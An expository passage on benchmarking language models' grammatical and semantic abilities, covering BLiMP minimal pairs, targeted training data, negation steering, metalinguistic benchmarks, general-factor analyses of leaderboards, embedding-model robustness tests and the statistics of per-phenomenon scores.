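- "Only the guest that the host invited has ever complained" is grammatical, but "The guest that only the host invited has ever complained" isn't. "Ever" needs a word such as "only" or "not" that applies to the whole clause, and in the second sentence "only" applies just to the host.
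- "It's himself that the guest blamed" is grammatical, but "It's himself that blamed the guest" isn't, because "himself" can't be the subject of "blamed".

| Model | Training text in tokens | All of BLiMP | "Only … ever" | "It's himself that …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 million | 74.8 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 billion | 80.1 | 57.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | over 15 trillion | 83.4 | 61.3 | 55.0 |
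| Llama-3 70B | over 15 trillion | 84.2 | 63.8 | 49.6 |

Llama-3 70B does no better than guessing on the reflexive pronouns. A perfect score on them would raise its average over 67 paradigms by only about 0.75 points.

Reporting a score for each of the 12 phenomena wouldn't necessarily reveal such a failure. The "only" paradigm belongs to a group about words like "ever". The first GPT-2 model in the table scored 20.9% on the "only" paradigm but 99.0% on another in the same group, where a plain "not" makes "ever" acceptable. It would be misleading to say that this model handles negative polarity.

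### Adding examples to the training text

A model might fail on a construction because the construction is rare in the training text, or because models of that kind can't learn it. To find out which, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine paradigms on which it scored below 50%. For each paradigm, they trained a new model from scratch, replacing 1% of the web text with documents that a larger language model had written in a wide range of genres. Each document had to include a sentence of the target type, which gave about 3,000 such sentences. They also trained a control model with 1% machine-written text that had no particular target.

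The sentences below are invented examples of the nine paradigms. Scores are in per cent.

| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Web text only | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guest that the host invited has ever complained. | The guest that only the host invited has ever complained. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| Each guest was there annoying the host. | There was each guest annoying the host. | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
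| The host forgot what the guest that arrived late devoured. | The host forgot that the guest that arrived late devoured. | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| Has the guest ever complained? | The guest has ever complained. | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| It's himself that the guest blamed. | It's himself that blamed the guest. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Who did the guest's insulting the host upset? | Who did the guest's insulting upset the host? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
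| The guest will eat which cake? | Which will the guest eat cake? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Which guests did the host invite and the waiter ignore? | Which did the host invite guests and the waiter ignore? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 |
| The guests that met the host blamed themselves. | The guests that met the host blamed himself. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Scores rose on eight of the nine. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data was the main bottleneck for all eight. That conclusion is too strong, because two of the eight stayed below 50% and another two barely passed it.

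The "himself" paradigm provides the best evidence. Training on text for the other constructions left the model's score on it between 28% and 51%, while training on text for "himself" raised the score to 78.9%. A hundredth of that text, with about 30 target sentences, was enough for 72.3%. So a small model can learn to get these pairs right from very few examples.

The jump from 20.9% to 69.4% on "only" is harder to interpret. Training on text for the other eight constructions also raised that score, to between 26% and 45%. A tenth of the targeted text gave a lower score than a hundredth did (31.0% against 41.9%). The published results don't include repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much of the gain was due to chance.

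It is also unclear what the model learned. A noun phrase follows "It's himself that" in the added sentences, whereas a verb follows it in the ungrammatical test sentences. A model could pick up that pattern without learning anything general about reflexive pronouns, much as BERT mastered the sentence types in HANS that it had trained on. The gain didn't carry over to the other reflexive paradigm, the last in the table, where the same model scored 49.9%.

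None of this explains Llama-3 70B's failure, because its training text almost certainly contains far more than 30 sentences like "It's himself that the guest blamed". Their share of the text may matter more than their number. During a longer training run, GPT-2's score on this paradigm rose and then fell. But Renduchintala and Bhatia didn't add targeted text to the training data of any model larger than GPT-2 Small, and Llama-3 dates from 2024, so we can infer little from these results about the best models of late 2026.

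Training can change which phenomena a model handles well without copying the test's templates. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) turned ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typos and putting shuffled sentences back in order. They trained models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters on a mix of these exercises and plain text. With plenty of source text, the larger model's BLiMP score rose from 79.0 to 80.8.

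Most of the change was in island effects, the restrictions on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about. (English allows "She cried because he broke the vase" but not "What did she cry because he broke?") The overall gain of 1.8 points hides a rise of 11.3 points for islands and a fall of 2.5 for binding, which includes reflexive pronouns.

### Probabilities and prompts

Another method is to show a model both sentences and ask which is grammatical. The two methods often give different results. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them. Yamaguchi and colleagues used probabilities for this reason.

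The methods disagree because they measure different probabilities. The first compares the probabilities of two sentences, while the second compares the probabilities of two answers, such as "1" and "2", after a prompt that contains both sentences. Suppose a model gives "The snakes hurt themselves" 40 times the probability of the wrong version, but answers "1" regardless of the sentences' order. It will pass every time under the first method and half the time under the second. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions may do badly on the prompt for that reason alone.

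Prompting can also give the better result. "There was" is a much more common way to start a sentence than "Each guest was there", so a model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "There was each guest annoying the host" even if it could explain what's wrong with it. Models that reason before answering have a further advantage because they can work through a rule that they would miss in a first guess.

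Which method is better depends on the purpose. Probabilities are closer to what a model would write, and prompts are closer to how it would perform as a proofreader or teacher. Testers can't always choose, because companies generally don't let outsiders see the probabilities their leading models assign to a text. This is probably one reason BLiMP scores mostly come from open models. Training a model to be a better assistant may also lower such scores. Foster and colleagues report that MultiBLiMP, which extends minimal pairs to 101 languages, found that instruction tuning can reduce accuracy.

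### Polarity items in 33 languages

MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, such as whether a verb matches its subject. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a rarer phenomenon, negative polarity items. These are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. "He doesn't live here anymore" is fine, but "He lives here anymore" isn't in most varieties of English. BLiMP has 7,000 sentence pairs that test negative polarity items, all built around the word "ever".

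BLiMPPI has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, built from natural sentences instead of templates. A program searches collections of grammatically analysed text for a polarity item, finds the word that makes it acceptable, and deletes or replaces that word or changes the form of the verb. Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0% across the languages, but only 78% in Icelandic. All twelve got more than 98% of the English pairs right, whereas early neural language models did badly on polarity items.

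#### Deleting a word or replacing it

Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so shorter sentences tend to be more probable. Deleting "not" therefore gives the ungrammatical sentence an advantage unrelated to grammar. Replacing it with another word of the same length avoids this.

Güven and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the seven languages that have both. The multilingual models scored 93.1% on replacements and 90.8% on deletions. The researchers conclude that length doesn't distort the results for neural models, because they expect a length effect to make deletions easier. But a length effect should favor the wrong sentence and make deletions harder, which is consistent with the lower score. A small length effect is therefore quite possible, though it is probably no larger than the 2.3-point gap, because some replacements also produce absurd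 sentences that are easier to reject.

#### Natural sentences and simple statistics

Critics of template tests object that the sentences are unnatural and that simple statistics may be enough to pass the tests. Using natural sentences answers the first objection but makes the labels less reliable. In English, "She talks to anyone" is acceptable without a negation, so deleting the "not" from a sentence with "anyone" may leave nothing wrong with it. When Güven and colleagues asked people to check pairs in 17 languages, they judged the intended contrast to be missing 9.6% of the time. The one person who checked English flagged 9 of 30 pairs. The researchers had deliberately included pairs that models got badly wrong, and they then corrected or removed faulty items, so the final error rate should be lower.

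To test the second objection, they trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting sequences in a large collection of text. It got 63.2% right. The table separates the pairs it got right from those it got wrong:

| Model | All pairs | 5-gram right | 5-gram wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 87.9 | 92.5 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 94.6 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
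| Average of 12 models | 92.0 | 94.5 | 87.7 |

A model that always made the same choice as the 5-gram would score 0% in the last column. The real models clearly do more than this, and the difference between the last two columns shrinks as models grow. Güven and colleagues recommend the 5-gram baseline for every test of this kind, and it is easy enough to run that there's little excuse for leaving it out.

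However, 5-grams capture only a narrow range of simple statistics. A model might just learn that "anymore" tends to occur in the same sentence as "not", however far apart they are. That would be enough for most BLiMPPI pairs, since the edit usually removes or replaces the negation. It wouldn't help with BLiMP's "only" paradigm, where both sentences contain the same words in a different order. Llama-3.1 70B scored 99.1% on English in BLiMPPI, while Llama-3 70B, its close relative, scored 63.8% on the "only" paradigm. The comparison is loose, because "only" also occurs with "ever" less often than "not" does. Still, it is a good argument for keeping some template tests, since pairs that differ only in the position of a word are hard to find in natural text.

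### From grammar to the meaning of "not"

A model can learn that "anymore" needs a "not" without learning how the "not" changes the sentence's meaning. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested this with sentences from psychology experiments. BERT had to fill the gap in "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". A model that accounts for the negation should assign "bird" a higher probability than "tree" in the first sentence and a lower one in the second. BERT showed no general understanding of negation.

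BERT did better on semantic roles. "Served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" but a poor one if "customer" and "waitress" are swapped. BERT was generally sensitive to the swap, though less so than people were.

Ettinger chose these items because people's brain responses to them are also revealing. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a response that is stronger for unexpected words. In a 1983 experiment, "bird" produced the weaker response typical of expected words, even after "A robin is not a". People know that the completed sentence is false, but this early response doesn't seem to take the negation into account.

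The test is a little unfair to language models because they learn to predict what people write, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger therefore added 16 items with negations that someone might actually use, such as that smokers find quitting "not very easy". Because the test has only 88 items in total, it is better for spotting gross failures than for comparing good models.

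Newer models certainly represent negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, located it inside six open multilingual models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, had the models translate them, and recorded the activations, the numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Averaging the differences over 150 pairs gives a direction for negation:

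d = (1/N) Σ (h_neg − h_pos)

where N is the number of pairs, and h_neg and h_pos are the activations for the negative and positive sentences. Next, they changed the activations of a new sentence while the model was translating it:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one, so that "He is not happy with the price" is translated as a sentence saying he is happy with it. A translation counted as a success only if its polarity changed, the rest of the meaning stayed the same, and it was fluent enough and in the right language.

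For English sentences, adding a negation worked 87% to 99% of the time and removing one worked 77% to 95%, depending on the model. Random directions of the same size never added a negation and rarely removed one. The direction from English sentences also worked in French, Vietnamese and Chinese, though less reliably for some models, and in four languages that were not used to choose it.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the information changed what the model wrote. It also eases the worry about artificial sentences, since directions derived from short invented sentences still worked on longer ones from FLORES-200. Success rates were at least 84% for two of the three models in that test, and ranged from 58% to 95% for the third, Llama-3.1 8B.

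Machine translation systems used to drop or reverse negations fairly often. Without interference, the models in this study almost always preserved polarity, so this failure has largely disappeared, at least for explicit verb negation in widely used languages. But translating a "not" is easier than reasoning with one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that current models often repeated their original answer when a negation was added to the question. A model may well represent the negation but fail to use it when answering.

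### Knowing facts about language

Some models are worse at answering questions about language than at using it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turns the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages, into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm".

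GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, Llama-3.3-70B 26.5% and Gemma-3-27B 24.6%. Random answers would average 23.4%. All three models scored below the 53.9% they would have averaged by always choosing the most common answer to each question, but they weren't told which answers were most common in the database, and most of the languages have almost no text online. GPT-4o got 70% right for English and 25% for Maricopa, a Native American language.

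Llama-3.3-70B got only 50% right even for English, a language it writes fluently. Some of the questions test the database's categories as much as grammar, such as whether English has an "average" or a "moderately large" number of consonants, which a fluent speaker could easily get wrong. All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so these scores are of little use for judging current models.

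#### Expert questions for newer models

The LALA benchmark includes much stronger models. Foster and colleagues collected 236 open-ended questions, each with an ideal answer, from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. People rated the responses of 17 models on a scale from 0 to 2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3% of the maximum, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%.

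Averaged over all 17 models, scores were higher for logic (45.3) than for linguistics (39.2) or literary and textual questions (36.9). The lowest score in any large category was 25.4, for questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording. One such question asks how a speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions, although he has none yet when he gives it. The three commercial models scored higher but had the same strengths and weaknesses. They earned full credit on 73% of the individual skills assessed in logic, 61% in linguistics and 53% in textual analysis.

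The human raters gave no model any credit for explaining what changes when someone rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

A low score doesn't always mean a model misunderstood the language. In one question, someone announces a long backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." Gemini's answer treated this as an invitation to tell the whole story. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but rejected it, while the ideal answer leaves both readings open. Many people who know the slang would agree with Gemini's answer. As with similarity ratings, the score partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Only one person rated each response, and the raters could see the models' names.

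Foster and colleagues also compared two base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 2.7 to 40.5 and a Mistral model's from 2.5 to 34.9. They take the uneven results as evidence that this further training adds linguistic skills piecemeal rather than producing a general ability to analyse language.

Much of the gain may come from a better ability to answer prompts, rather than from more knowledge of grammar. A base model may continue a question with another question, or with nothing useful, whatever it has learned about grammar. GPT-2 Small, which also has no assistant training, can get 80% of BLiMP right when scored on the probabilities it assigns to sentences. The base models in LALA also had shorter limits on their answers. To separate knowledge from the ability to answer questions, Foster and colleagues would need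 to test the same distinctions in both versions of a model with minimal pairs as well as prompts.

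## Whether a profile of scores helps in choosing a model

Separate scores for negation, semantic roles and other phenomena can reveal differences that an average hides, but someone has to produce them, read them and decide how much each one matters. A single score takes less work, since a developer can calculate it for a new model with a standard program and anyone can sort 300 models by it in seconds. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, a single score may also be all that most people need.

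### One general factor

Language models' scores on different benchmarks largely rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks, which include science questions, coding and paid professional work. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79.

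Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the twelve scores that captures the most variation between models. Here that sum captured 79.4% of it. Human intelligence tests show a similar pattern, which psychologists call a general factor.

Zhu also tested whether several numbers predict a model's results better than one. The test hides one benchmark, condenses the other eleven into either one factor or three, and uses these to predict the hidden scores. With linear prediction methods, which worked best, three factors did better than one on the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work. But they reduced the mean squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better.

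This is good evidence for using an average to compare language models in general, but weaker evidence for using one to choose from a shortlist. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A shortlist usually contains only recent models.

Suppose general ability varies half as much within the shortlist as across the leaderboard. The variance it explains then falls to a quarter, from 0.794 to about 0.20, while the variance it doesn't explain may still be about 0.21. General ability would account for only about half of the variance among the shortlisted models.

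The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. But the later group has only four models, so this is only weak evidence.

### Room for a specific failure

Scores can show a strong general factor even when models fail badly on one phenomenon, because correlations describe how models compare with each other, not how good they are. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on negation than on everything else, the correlation between the two scores would be 1.

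The factor also reflects only the benchmarks that go into it. None of Zhu's twelve isolates a linguistic phenomenon, and a phenomenon that matters for only a few items in each would barely affect the correlations. Even for these benchmarks, the unexplained 20.6% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of √0.206, or about 0.45 standard deviations. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, a model's score will typically be about 7 points above or below what its general ability predicts.

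Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one general factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models, mostly from 2025, picture puzzles that involve completing a pattern. The best model got 49% right, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study, and the models' puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. The puzzles test vision as well as reasoning, so they aren't evidence about negation, but they show how little a general score can reveal about an ability that its components don't test.

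The case for a single score is weaker for embedding models. Sentence Smith's ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with MTEB's, and HEROS found encoders with nearly equal STS averages that treated negation very differently. In the MTEB results that *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* compiles, one model is best at semantic similarity, another at clustering and reranking, and LaBSE at matching translations. LaBSE does much worse at retrieval because it was trained on a different kind of similarity.

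### Scores for each kind of rewriting

Several recent benchmarks replace the single score with a profile of scores. The most detailed is *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, May 2026). It uses a language model, Gemma 3, to rewrite the texts of 32 datasets from MTEB and MMTEB during the test. Because the rewriting is partly random, Frank and Afli repeated it three times. They tested 16 embedding models, 11 of them on the 19 English datasets.

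HTEB groups eight kinds of rewriting under wording, length and language. For each group, Frank and Afli used Kendall's τ to compare the models' rankings before and after the rewriting. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of model pairs that keep their order. A random reshuffle would give 50%.

| Change | Kinds of rewriting | Pairs in the same order, English |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase, translation into another language and back, change of formality | 87% |
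| Length | Expansion, summary, expansion followed by summary | 81% |
| Language | Translation of all texts into one language, or of each into its own | 69% |

On English data, the average score fell by 8.4 points. NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth, while F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. The models' weaknesses also differed in part. Llama-Nemotron-8B gained 2.5 points when the English texts became longer but lost 12.6 when each text was in a different language. In three model families, larger models scored higher than smaller ones and handled changes of language better. However, they generally lost about as much from the rewriting.

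The new ranking is an average, however, and a third of it comes from changes of language. Someone who searches only English documents doesn't need those, and Frank and Afli advise such users to leave them out. Without them, the average drop on English data is only 4.6 points. The separate scores for wording and length are more useful to these users than either the old ranking or the new one.

Some of the lost points may also reflect changes in meaning. People rated the rewritten English texts 4.1 out of 5 on average for making the intended change while preserving the meaning. In a small check on STS Benchmark pairs, rewriting changed people's similarity ratings by no more than one point in 88% to 96% of cases. But one point is a fifth of the scale, and HTEB still scores models against the original labels.

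An earlier version, *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025), used only paraphrases. Five embedding models lost an average of 1.7 to 5.1 points on STS datasets, and the larger Qwen3 models lost at least as much as the smallest.

#### When word overlap wins

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compares five commercial embedding models with four simple text measures in five categories. One category, information sensitivity, tests whether similarity falls by the right amount as a document changes. Plain word overlap, the same formula Sentence Smith uses, scored 0.905, while the best embedding model scored 0.794.

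This looks like an embarrassing result for embeddings, but it depends heavily on how the test defines the right amount. Goel and colleagues either insert meaningless filler text or remove part of the document. If p is the amount of text inserted or removed, as a share of the original, the correct similarity is

1 − p / (1 + p) = 1 / (1 + p)

Suppose a document has 100 distinct words and the filler adds 50 new ones. The two versions share 100 of 150 distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. The target for p = 0.5 is 1/1.5, also 0.67. For insertions, the target nearly equals word overlap if the number of distinct words grows in proportion to the document's length.

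The detailed results fit this explanation. Averaged over six datasets, word overlap scored 0.96 on insertions, while the best embedding model scored 0.77. On removals, where the formula matches word overlap less closely, Cohere's embed-v4.0 scored 0.87, slightly higher than word overlap at 0.85.

The test is also a poor measure of how well a method detects changes such as negation. Adding one "not" to a 1,000-word contract gives p = 0.001, so the formula sets the correct similarity at 0.999, even if the "not" reverses the contract's main obligation. Word overlap scored 0.423 on SAGE's overall average, lower than every embedding model, the weakest of which scored 0.458. Someone who needs to measure how much of a document has changed might still prefer word overlap, but choosing by the average would have led them to reject it.

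#### Rewriting is not a phenomenon

A profile from HTEB or PTEB can't replace controlled tests. Both benchmarks change the wording and try to keep the meaning, so they mainly reveal models that react too much to changes in wording. Controlled tests of negation or semantic roles change the meaning but keep most of the words, so they reveal models that react too little to changes in meaning. In the four-cell table about locking the shop, HTEB and PTEB correspond to comparisons within the top row, and the controlled tests correspond to comparisons within a column.

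A model could recognise paraphrases well but fail to distinguish who did what to whom. If it gives "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" the same embedding, it may still recognise every paraphrase of either sentence, and it would then score as robust on HTEB. HTEB's three groups help predict how a model will handle longer or less formal queries, but they don't measure whether it can tell these two sentences apart.

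### The right behaviour depends on the use

A buyer couldn't choose a model from even a perfect score for negation, because applications differ in how an embedding should treat it. A search engine may need to return both "The shop is open on Sundays" and "The shop is not open on Sundays" to someone who asks about Sunday opening. A cosine of 0.95 between the two sentences would be fine for that search, but a duplicate filter has to keep them apart, and at that similarity it could delete the only accurate one.

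Cao measured where current models place a negation on this scale. For each pair in the STS Benchmark's training data, he negated the first sentence and checked whether the models placed the original closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. For pairs that people had rated between 3 and 4 out of 5, the negation was closer 52% of the time. The models treated a negation much like a sentence that is roughly equivalent but differs in some important information. That is too close for a duplicate filter, though these negations also share more words with the original than most of the other sentences do.

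People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent. The embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave this pair a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. A filter that merged all pairs above 0.9 would therefore merge the first sentence with its negation but not with its near-duplicate.

Different arrangements of embeddings also seem to suit different tasks. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied 25 embedding models on datasets of paired texts. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each text and measured how much the two sets overlapped. On translation pairs, models with more overlap nearly always had higher benchmark scores, with correlations up to 0.97. Most question-answering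 datasets gave similar results.

On RTE3, where they paired premises with contradictions, the correlation in English was −0.23 without a prompt and −0.06 with one. Placing a text and its partner in similar surroundings helps when the partner is a translation or an answer, but there is no obvious reason it should help when the partner is a contradiction. The dataset had only 90 pairs, and the correlation was higher in Italian, so the contrast is tentative.

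### Adapting one model to different uses

A profile may be a reason to adjust a model rather than replace it. Cao's reweighting method is a small adapter that needs triplets of a text, a paraphrase and a negation. It works in three steps:

1. For each position in the embedding, calculate how much it adds to the cosine with the paraphrase and subtract what it adds to the cosine with the negation.
2. Average this difference over the triplets and divide by the highest average, so that the most useful position has the value 1. Call the result for position k v̄ₖ.
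3. Multiply the number at each position by a weight:

wₖ = e^(a·v̄ₖ) / Σ e^(a·v̄ⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions j. The setting a controls how strongly the adapter favours negation. At a = 0 all weights are equal, which gives the ordinary cosine. At a = 2 the most useful position gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a position that contributes nothing.

Cao tested the adapter on simple negations from the STS Benchmark, where eight newer models had to choose between a close paraphrase and a negation. The adapter raised their average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.9%. It slightly reduced general performance, lowering the models' average correlation with human similarity ratings from 86.6 to 85.7.

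The weights learned from the STS Benchmark improved SemAntoNeg accuracy by only 2.4 points. The larger gain, about 15 points, came from weights the adapter learned from SemAntoNeg itself. Cao didn't report how those weights affected the correlation with human ratings, so we can't assume they harmed it as little as the STS Benchmark weights did. Cao also didn't measure how either set of weights affects retrieval or clustering.

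But Cao recommends using the adapter only for tasks that depend on negation, and the original embeddings for everything else. A news archive could search with the ordinary cosine and remove duplicates with the weighted one, using the same stored embeddings. This is an advantage over retraining, which improved negation in Truong and colleagues' experiment but lowered the average retrieval score by seven points. So a low score for negation isn't always a good reason to reject a model.

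### The price of detail

Dividing a test into many scores leaves fewer items for each. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Items | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. A test with 1,000 items can give one fairly precise total or ten rough scores for ten phenomena. Precise scores for all ten would need about 10,000 items. Writing that many would take between 170 and 500 hours at the usual pace of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. Using templates takes much less time, but they produce near-identical sentences, which make the real margin wider than the calculated one.

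Comparing two models adds further uncertainty. If both score about 80% on separate samples of 100 items, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 11 points. Testing both on the same items usually reduces this margin, because the same items tend to be hard for both. Zhu cites *Measuring what Matters*, which found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for model comparisons.

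A profile also makes chance findings more likely. Suppose two models are equally good at each of 20 phenomena, and a tester compares them on each at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer could then truthfully report a significant advantage on, say, antonyms that would disappear with a new set of items.

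Frank and Afli guard against this in HTEB with the Holm correction, which adjusts the threshold each p-value must meet. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none. The correction sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once one test fails, all later tests fail too. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes because it is below 0.05/3 (about 0.017), and the second fails because it is above 0.05/2 (0.025). The third therefore also fails, although it would have been significant on its own. After the correction, all eight kinds of rewriting in HTEB significantly lowered scores on English data, but only three had a significant effect on multilingual data.

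The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to choose a few relevant tests before looking at any results. For HTEB, Frank and Afli suggest paraphrasing plus either expansion or summary, and translation only if users will write in several languages. The same approach works for phenomena. Someone who needs a duplicate filter could use the general score to pick three candidates, then test them on negation and semantic roles with 1,000 items each. Comparing every pair of models on both phenomena takes six significance tests, so the strictest Holm threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.008. With 20 phenomena, it would take 60 tests, and the strictest threshold would be about 0.0008.
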